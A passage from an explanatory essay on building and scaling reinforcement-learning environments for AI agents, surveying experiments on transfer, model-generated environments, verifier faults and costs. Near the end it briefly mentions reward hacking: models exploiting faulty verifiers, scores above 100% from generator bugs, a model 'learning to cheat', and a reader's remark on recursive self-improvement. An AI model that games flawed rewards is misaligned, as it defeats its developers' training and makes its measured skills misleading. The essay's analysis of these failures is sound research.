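| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 14-fold |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 7% | about 550-fold |

The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject. When there were few environments, adding tasks barely helped. This suggests that the customer-support model should have learned little from 1,000 tasks in one environment. Perhaps it did better because it was more than 20 times as large as any model He and colleagues trained, and so had more existing skills to draw on.

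In the mathematics experiment, the environments were all variants of one Python tool, and the tests were new mathematics problems. The coding experiment is better evidence of transfer. He and colleagues kept the number of environments at 64 but replaced 64 variants of one repository with 8 variants each of 8 repositories. The success rate on repositories not used in training rose from 18.0% to 26.1%. An expert system could not have made such a gain on cases nobody had prepared it for.

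This experiment also helps answer the question that the distance formula leaves open. Across coding, web and application tasks, α was 0.44 for new worlds (separate repositories, websites or applications), 0.28 for changes to an existing world's tools, rules or verifier, and 0.07 for changes only to its content, such as the starting data. A developer that already has a copy of Slack would therefore probably gain more from a copy of different software than from rearranging the tools in the copy it has.

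The price of new worlds could reverse that choice. He et al. calculate that new worlds are the best use of money only if they cost less than about $40 each, and they think a repository with a working verifier probably costs more than that. A $20,000 copy of a website is far over the limit. But their calculation assumes a program generates tasks for about 18 cents each. The limit would be much higher for a developer who pays vendors $200 to $2,000 per task.

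### Where the gains flatten

Even at an α of 0.41, later environments add little. If the fitted curve held from the first environment onward, the first 256 environments would eliminate about 90% of the removable loss and the next 256 only another 2.5%. The pattern was similar for Agent-World, a project that built environments from material on the web. Its average score in four fields roughly doubled with the first few hundred environments and then leveled off, according to Jiaxin Zhang's *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (2026). *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reviews several such projects and concludes that gains grow with the logarithm of the number of environments but stop quickly if the environments are too alike.

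The curve resembles the one calculated earlier for a program that memorizes situations, where an exponent of 0.44 would correspond to an *a* of about 1.8. But a program that memorized repositories would do no better in new ones, so if a heavy tail explains the curve, the tail must consist of skills that many repositories share. This is only a guess, because other mechanisms produce similar curves.

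Adding environments can also make a model worse. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, collected 200 environments in which a model has to interpret images of its surroundings. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on all 200 and another on 30 chosen for variety, using the same total compute for each.

| Training | New one-step environments | New multi-step environments |
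|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 environments | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 chosen environments | 21.0 | 12.2 |

To choose the 30, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 split recorded attempts into small abilities, such as identifying the target's position, and found 72 that mattered. They then picked environments that together used all 72, avoiding those that closely resembled one already chosen or that would push the model's weights in opposite directions. When they left out the check for opposing changes, nearly all of the benefit disappeared. Environments can therefore interfere with each other, as MYCIN's rules did. The interference was much weaker when the same environments described everything in text. Compared with training a separate model for each environment, training on a mixture reduced performance by 1.3% with text and 10.7% with images.

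The result matches the earlier example of 20 office skills, in which a few well-chosen environments cover every skill and the rest mostly repeat them. The fixed budget exaggerates the effect, though, because each of the 200 environments got much less training than each of the 30. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 200 may not have had enough. Bai and colleagues, also using a fixed budget, found that training on all 243 harnesses worked less well than training on the 18 they chose.

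Even training on the 30 chosen environments left a large generalization gap. Before training, the model scored about the same in those environments as in new ones, but afterward it scored 16.7 points higher in the ones it had practiced in. Training raised its score by 24.6 points in those environments and by 7.2 points in new one-step environments, so roughly 30% of the improvement carried over.

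### What the model already knew

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does at least occasionally. DeepSeek discarded every invented task that its model failed in all 100 attempts, and Chen and colleagues kept tasks for reinforcement learning if their model solved them in one to five of eight attempts. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities a model already has. In their tests on mathematics, coding and visual-reasoning problems, the trained models did better with a single try, but the original models solved as many problems or more when given enough tries.

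Mehta and colleagues ran every Toolathlon task three times in the customer-support experiment, which allows a small check on this argument. Training raised the number of tasks the model solved at least once from 32 to 38, and the number it solved all three times from 10 to 19. The larger gain was in reliability, which fits the argument, but three tries are far too few to show what the original model might eventually have solved.

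A model's earlier training also affects how much of what it learns transfers. Endless Terminals is a set of 3,255 generated tasks in which a model types commands to an operating system. *SPADE* (2026) cites it as evidence that adding environments improves performance on an outside benchmark, TerminalBench 2.0. Jiaxin Zhang, however, reports large gains on the project's own tasks but little transfer unless the model had first learned from worked examples, which teach it to issue commands in the right format.

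If Yue and colleagues are right, developers can't expect environments to teach a model something it has no idea how to do. Models would still differ greatly from expert systems such as MYCIN, which had no unused abilities to bring out. Pretraining gives a model much of the background knowledge that Lenat's staff tried to enter by hand. A vendor writing a refund task doesn't have to explain what a calendar is or why a customer might be annoyed. The environment only has to give the model practice in applying such knowledge reliably in a particular kind of software.

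None of these experiments isolates the contribution of pretraining, which would require training the same network with and without it. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) comes closer by training different models to answer questions about a fictional world. Qwen2.5 models learned to make more searches as the questions got harder, while a small Llama model did so only up to a point. The models all trained in the same world, so the difference probably came from what they could already do. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek say their model knows less about the world than the leading models, and they plan to fix this by using more computing power for pretraining.

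### How new is a new environment?

Any of these gains could look more general than it is if the test environments resemble the training ones. *PhantomEnvironments* addresses one version of this problem by testing its models in new worlds that shared no facts with any of their training data, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. They did about as well in a newly generated world, and in another ten times as large, as in the world where they had trained. But they could search the new worlds in the same way as the old one, so this tests new content more than new rules.

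Public benchmarks have a different weakness because people who build training environments know which benchmarks others will judge them by, and may produce similar tasks without copying any. According to Jiaxin Zhang, most projects check for overlap only roughly, such as by excluding certain repositories or relying on release dates, and few measure whether the tasks are similar in meaning.

Outsiders also can't tell what a model practiced before an experiment began. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that several leading developers rely heavily on synthetic tasks for this kind of training but don't release them. GLM 4.6 may have trained on simulated shops before Surge AI's researchers trained it in theirs. If so, its improvement in retail customer service could partly be an old skill becoming more reliable. Earlier practice could also hide transfer, because a model that already does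 well has less room to improve.

A more convincing experiment would leave whole kinds of work out of training, such as everything involving customers or orders, and test the model on them. Researchers could rank the tests by how closely each resembles anything in the training set and measure how quickly the gains shrink as the resemblance decreases. The developers that buy environments are best placed to try this, because they know what their models were trained on. When a vendor delivers a new environment, the developer could test two versions of its model on it before using it for training, one version trained on all earlier purchases and the other on only half of them. If the first version does no better, the extra environments added little that carries over to the new one.

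## Can AI models build the environments themselves?

Developers need many different environments, and people have done most of the work of building them. Expert systems needed many rules, and people did most of that work too, so some builders tried to get a program to write the rules instead.

### Learning rules from examples

DENDRAL, Feigenbaum's program for working out the structure of molecules, needed rules for how molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that weighs the fragments. Lindsay and colleagues (1993) recall in *DENDRAL* that encoding the program's knowledge took thousands of hours. In the 1970s the group wrote Meta-DENDRAL to find such rules automatically. Chemists gave it molecules of known structure along with their measured fragments. It started from a loose theory that almost any bond can break, with a few restrictions, such as that double bonds stay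 intact. It then looked for arrangements of atoms that predicted the breaks. Meta-DENDRAL rediscovered known rules and found new ones for a family of steroids, which the group published in a chemistry journal. But chemists chose the molecules and supplied the restrictions and the terms for describing atoms.

The British AI researcher Donald Michie wanted to build expert systems in general this way, because specialists who can't state their rules can often still classify examples. He challenged the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan to write a program that could learn to recognize lost positions in a chess endgame, and Quinlan developed ID3 in response. In *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986), Quinlan estimated that interviewing experts typically produced "a few rules per man day", while a complex system might need thousands.

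ID3 learns a tree of questions, starting with the most informative one. Quinlan's example has 14 Saturday mornings, 9 suitable for some activity and 5 unsuitable. The uncertainty about a morning picked at random is

−(9/14) log₂(9/14) − (5/14) log₂(5/14) = 0.940 bits

Knowing whether the morning is sunny, overcast or rainy removes 0.246 bits of this uncertainty on average. Humidity removes 0.151, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029. ID3 therefore splits the mornings by outlook first, then repeats the calculation within each group.

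In one version of the chess problem, ID3 learned from a fifth of 715 distinct cases and classified over 84% of the others correctly. Westinghouse credited a commercial descendant of the program with raising revenue by more than $10 million a year. Induction saved experts from having to state their rules, but someone still had to devise the 49 yes-or-no features that described the chess positions and supply the right answer for every example. If a lost position and a safe one had the same features, no decision tree could separate them.

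### How a model generates an environment

A language model can also propose what matters. In *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a model works from existing collections of tasks and infers the setting each task implies. For example, a request to return a lamp suggests a shop's order system. The software also removes near-duplicates.

The model then lists the information the shop must keep track of, the shop's rules, and the tools an agent can use, such as `find_order` and `issue_refund`. It writes all of this as a Python program. A second model tries out the tools, sometimes with requests that should fail, such as refunding an order that doesn't exist. A third model reads the code and judges whether each tool behaved correctly. EnvScaler runs 100 of these tests and discards the environment if it passes fewer than 85%.

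Next, a model fills the database with customers and orders and writes a task based on them, such as refunding a customer's broken lamp but not the chair. It breaks the task into conditions and writes a short program to check each one in the final database. The reward is the share of conditions met. An agent that refunded both items would get half the reward, but so would one that did nothing, since it would not have refunded the chair.

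Generated tasks also need evidence that they can be solved. According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, Endless Terminals had a strong model try each task 16 times and kept only those it solved at least once, which eliminated about half. EnvScaler tries to make its tasks possible by basing them on the database. In a sample of 50 tasks, a small model's best of eight attempts earned 69% of the credit on average, and it is hard to know how much of the rest was too hard for the model and how much was impossible.

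The last step is to remove tasks that the learner always passes or always fails. A system called GenEnv also trains the generator, rewarding it for tasks that the learner solves about half the time.

For software, one shortcut is to break code that already works. SWE-smith changes a repository's code until a test fails, and the learner has to repair it. The failed test serves as the verifier, and the original code proves that a solution exists.

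### Cost and rejects

EnvScaler produced 191 environments with about 7,000 tasks. Each environment cost about $1.02, three-quarters of it for testing, and each task about 6 cents. At those rates the whole collection cost about $640, not counting rejects, which is within the usual price range for a single purchased task. But these environments average 19 tools and have no screens to click on, so they are much simpler than a copy of Slack.

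*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer account of the rejects. The researchers generated small text-based worlds from 100 themes, at an average of $4.12 each. Ninety ran properly, 87 of those could produce valid levels, and 65 passed a final test in which two models played. The test discarded a world if the weaker model consistently scored higher, on the assumption that its rewards were close to random. The researchers then chose 36 of the 65 for variety and suitable difficulty, which works out to about $11 per world kept.

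People had reviewed and edited 25 of the themes, and 80% of those led to a world that passed, compared with 60% of the themes a model wrote alone. With so few reviewed themes, the difference could partly be luck. The reviewers helped mostly by removing inconsistent rules. Both projects used models from 2025, and current models would probably produce fewer rejects.

The tests also missed some faults. Agents occasionally scored more than 100% because the generated code set the maximum score too low. Some worlds were deliberately counterintuitive, with poison that restored health, for example. Models scored higher in these than in the ordinary worlds, even though reversing the descriptions in ordinary worlds cut scores by 69%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the generator had probably made the counterintuitive worlds simpler. A developer that asks a model for difficult environments could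 likewise get easy ones.

### Code or a learned simulator

A language model can also simulate the shop directly by reading each action and predicting what would happen next. This is a learned world model, like the ones that generate sensor data for self-driving cars. It doesn't need code for the shop and can respond to actions no programmer expected. Zhang, Kong and colleagues consider such models broader and more open-ended than code, but harder to control and verify.

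The main problem with learned simulators is consistency. A simulator might confirm the refund for the lamp and ten steps later say the lamp was never refunded. In a coded shop, the refund stays in the database, where a verifier can find it. EnvScaler combines the two methods in some of its tasks, with code running the shop and a language model playing the customer. This division is sensible because the database should stay consistent, while real customers forget things and contradict themselves.

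Code can also make checking more thorough. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes AutoWebWorld, which represents a website as a fixed set of states and the actions that lead from one to another. A program can then list and verify the possible routes through the site, although this would be difficult for a site as complicated as Slack.

### Aiming at the learner's weaknesses

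Another approach is to modify an existing environment to suit the learner. In *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model studies an agent's attempts, diagnoses a weakness and changes the environment to expose it. For example, if an agent submits bug fixes without testing them, the model can block submissions until the agent has run the tests. In a household task, it might hide a mug in a drawer so that the agent has to search for it. The model then checks the change against new attempts by the agent.

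The researchers compared three sources of environments on SWE-bench Verified, using 300 from each.

| Source of environments | Success rate on other tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 47.67% |
| Generated by SWE-smith | 50.37% |
| Original, unmodified | 52.13% |
| Modified to target weaknesses | 54.79% |

This experiment didn't train the model's weights. Software extracted short written lessons from the agent's attempts, 15 from each set of 300 environments, and the agent looked up relevant ones when it faced a new task. Generated environments might do better in reinforcement learning, where a model can benefit from thousands of repetitions in ways that 15 lessons can't capture. The comparison also matched only the number of environments, and the targeted ones required extra attempts to diagnose weaknesses and test the changes. In the main comparison on the same benchmark, results from the three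 sources had standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.7 points, so the gaps in the table are somewhat uncertain.

A smaller test did train the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model. The model succeeded on 87.9% of familiar kinds of household tasks after training on targeted environments, compared with 81.4% after training on the originals. With targeted environments, its success rate was slightly lower on unfamiliar kinds of tasks (88.8% versus 89.6%) and higher on a simulated shopping site (67.4% versus 66.0%). This test didn't include generated environments.

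EnvHarness keeps the original verifiers, so a model doesn't have to write new ones. It also keeps their faults, and OpenAI found many such faults when it audited SWE-bench Verified.

### Errors that the generator and solver share

Suppose a model writes a bookkeeping task about a £120 purchase that includes 20% sales tax. The tax is £20, but the model takes 20% of £120 and writes a verifier that expects £24. If a copy of the same model then tries the task to check that it can be solved, it may make the same mistake and pass. In training, the verifier would reward £24 and reject £20.

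Keeping only the tasks that a model can solve can increase the share of faulty ones. Suppose 5% of generated verifiers are wrong, and the solver makes the same mistake as the verifier in 80% of those cases but solves only half of the sound tasks. Of every 1,000 tasks, 40 faulty and 475 sound ones pass, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 7.8%. If an unrelated solver made the same mistake only 5% of the time, the faulty share would fall to about 0.5%. A developer should therefore use different models to write and solve tasks, though models that learned from the same web pages may still share mistakes.

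Generated environments can also be too clean. Song and colleagues acknowledge that theirs don't simulate slow connections, network faults or the error patterns of real systems, and that a model's representation of business rules may be biased. Quinlan had found a similar problem with ID3. When real cases contained many errors, a tree learned from clean examples did worse than one learned from examples with similar errors.

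Better models should reduce these problems, but a model can't work out from general knowledge alone that one company's managers always waive the refund deadline for their two largest customers. It has to learn that from records, an employee or its own experience at the company.

### Greenblatt's argument

Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that further improvements to training environments would help continue the existing trend in AI progress, not exceed it. Better environments had probably already driven much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so Greenblatt did not expect the jump that some people predicted once companies replaced their crude environments with good ones. Greenblatt still expected companies to spend heavily on environments, and calculated that $1 billion would buy a million of them at $1,000 each.

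One counterargument was that models would soon build good environments themselves. Greenblatt replied that models would first help people build mediocre ones, so any acceleration would probably be gradual. To build good ones mostly alone, a model might need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours. Greenblatt guessed that this ability was about three years away.

A reader replied on the Redwood Research blog that automating the building of environments seemed a plausible route to recursive self-improvement, since better models could build better environments and learn from them. The reader also asked whether models were really many years from writing most of the software for something like "GPT Plays Pokemon", in which a model plays the video game.

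The reader's doubts look justified on that example. Claude Fable 5.2 has since written the example's keyboard games, although that was only one publicized success. Within about three months of Greenblatt's post, DeepSeek had trained a model on environments that an AI agent built. Three years now looks too long for many kinds of software environment.

But Greenblatt was right to expect people to remain involved at first. Plato still pays professionals to recreate their jobs, and human maintainers wrote FrontierCode's tasks. According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, systems that repeatedly generate new environments from a model's failures had mostly run for only a couple of rounds by June 2026.

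It is harder to tell whether better environments have pushed progress above the trend. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sharply in about a year, but developers also improved their base models and the software around them. Much of the progress that changed Patel's forecast was in mathematics, where many problems don't require an elaborate simulated workplace.

### What people still have to do

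Models can already do much of the programming, such as writing tools, filling databases and producing many variations of a task. As this work gets cheaper, training and checking make up a larger share of the cost. Greenblatt put the computing cost of training on one hard software task at $10 to $1,000. Another reader thought this was too low, because training might use 10,000 attempts per task instead of 100 to 1,000. That would put the cost at $1,000 to $10,000, a range that includes Mechanize's estimate of $2,400.

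A faulty task that cost 6 cents to write could waste $2,400, or 40,000 times as much. Paying an expert $100 to review each task would save money if the expert caught faults in more than about 4% of them. The review would be worth even more if it kept the model from learning to cheat.

A developer can avoid some of this by using environments to produce worked examples for training instead of scores, though someone still has to make sure the examples are good. One founder told Epoch AI that developers trailing the leaders tend to prefer training on worked examples, partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

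How much expert time automation saves therefore depends on where the right answers come from. When a generator breaks working code, the original code is the right answer. For the biologist's macrophages, a model could quickly write a program to display slides and score guesses, but someone in the laboratory would still have to label the dots, just as someone had to label the examples for ID3.
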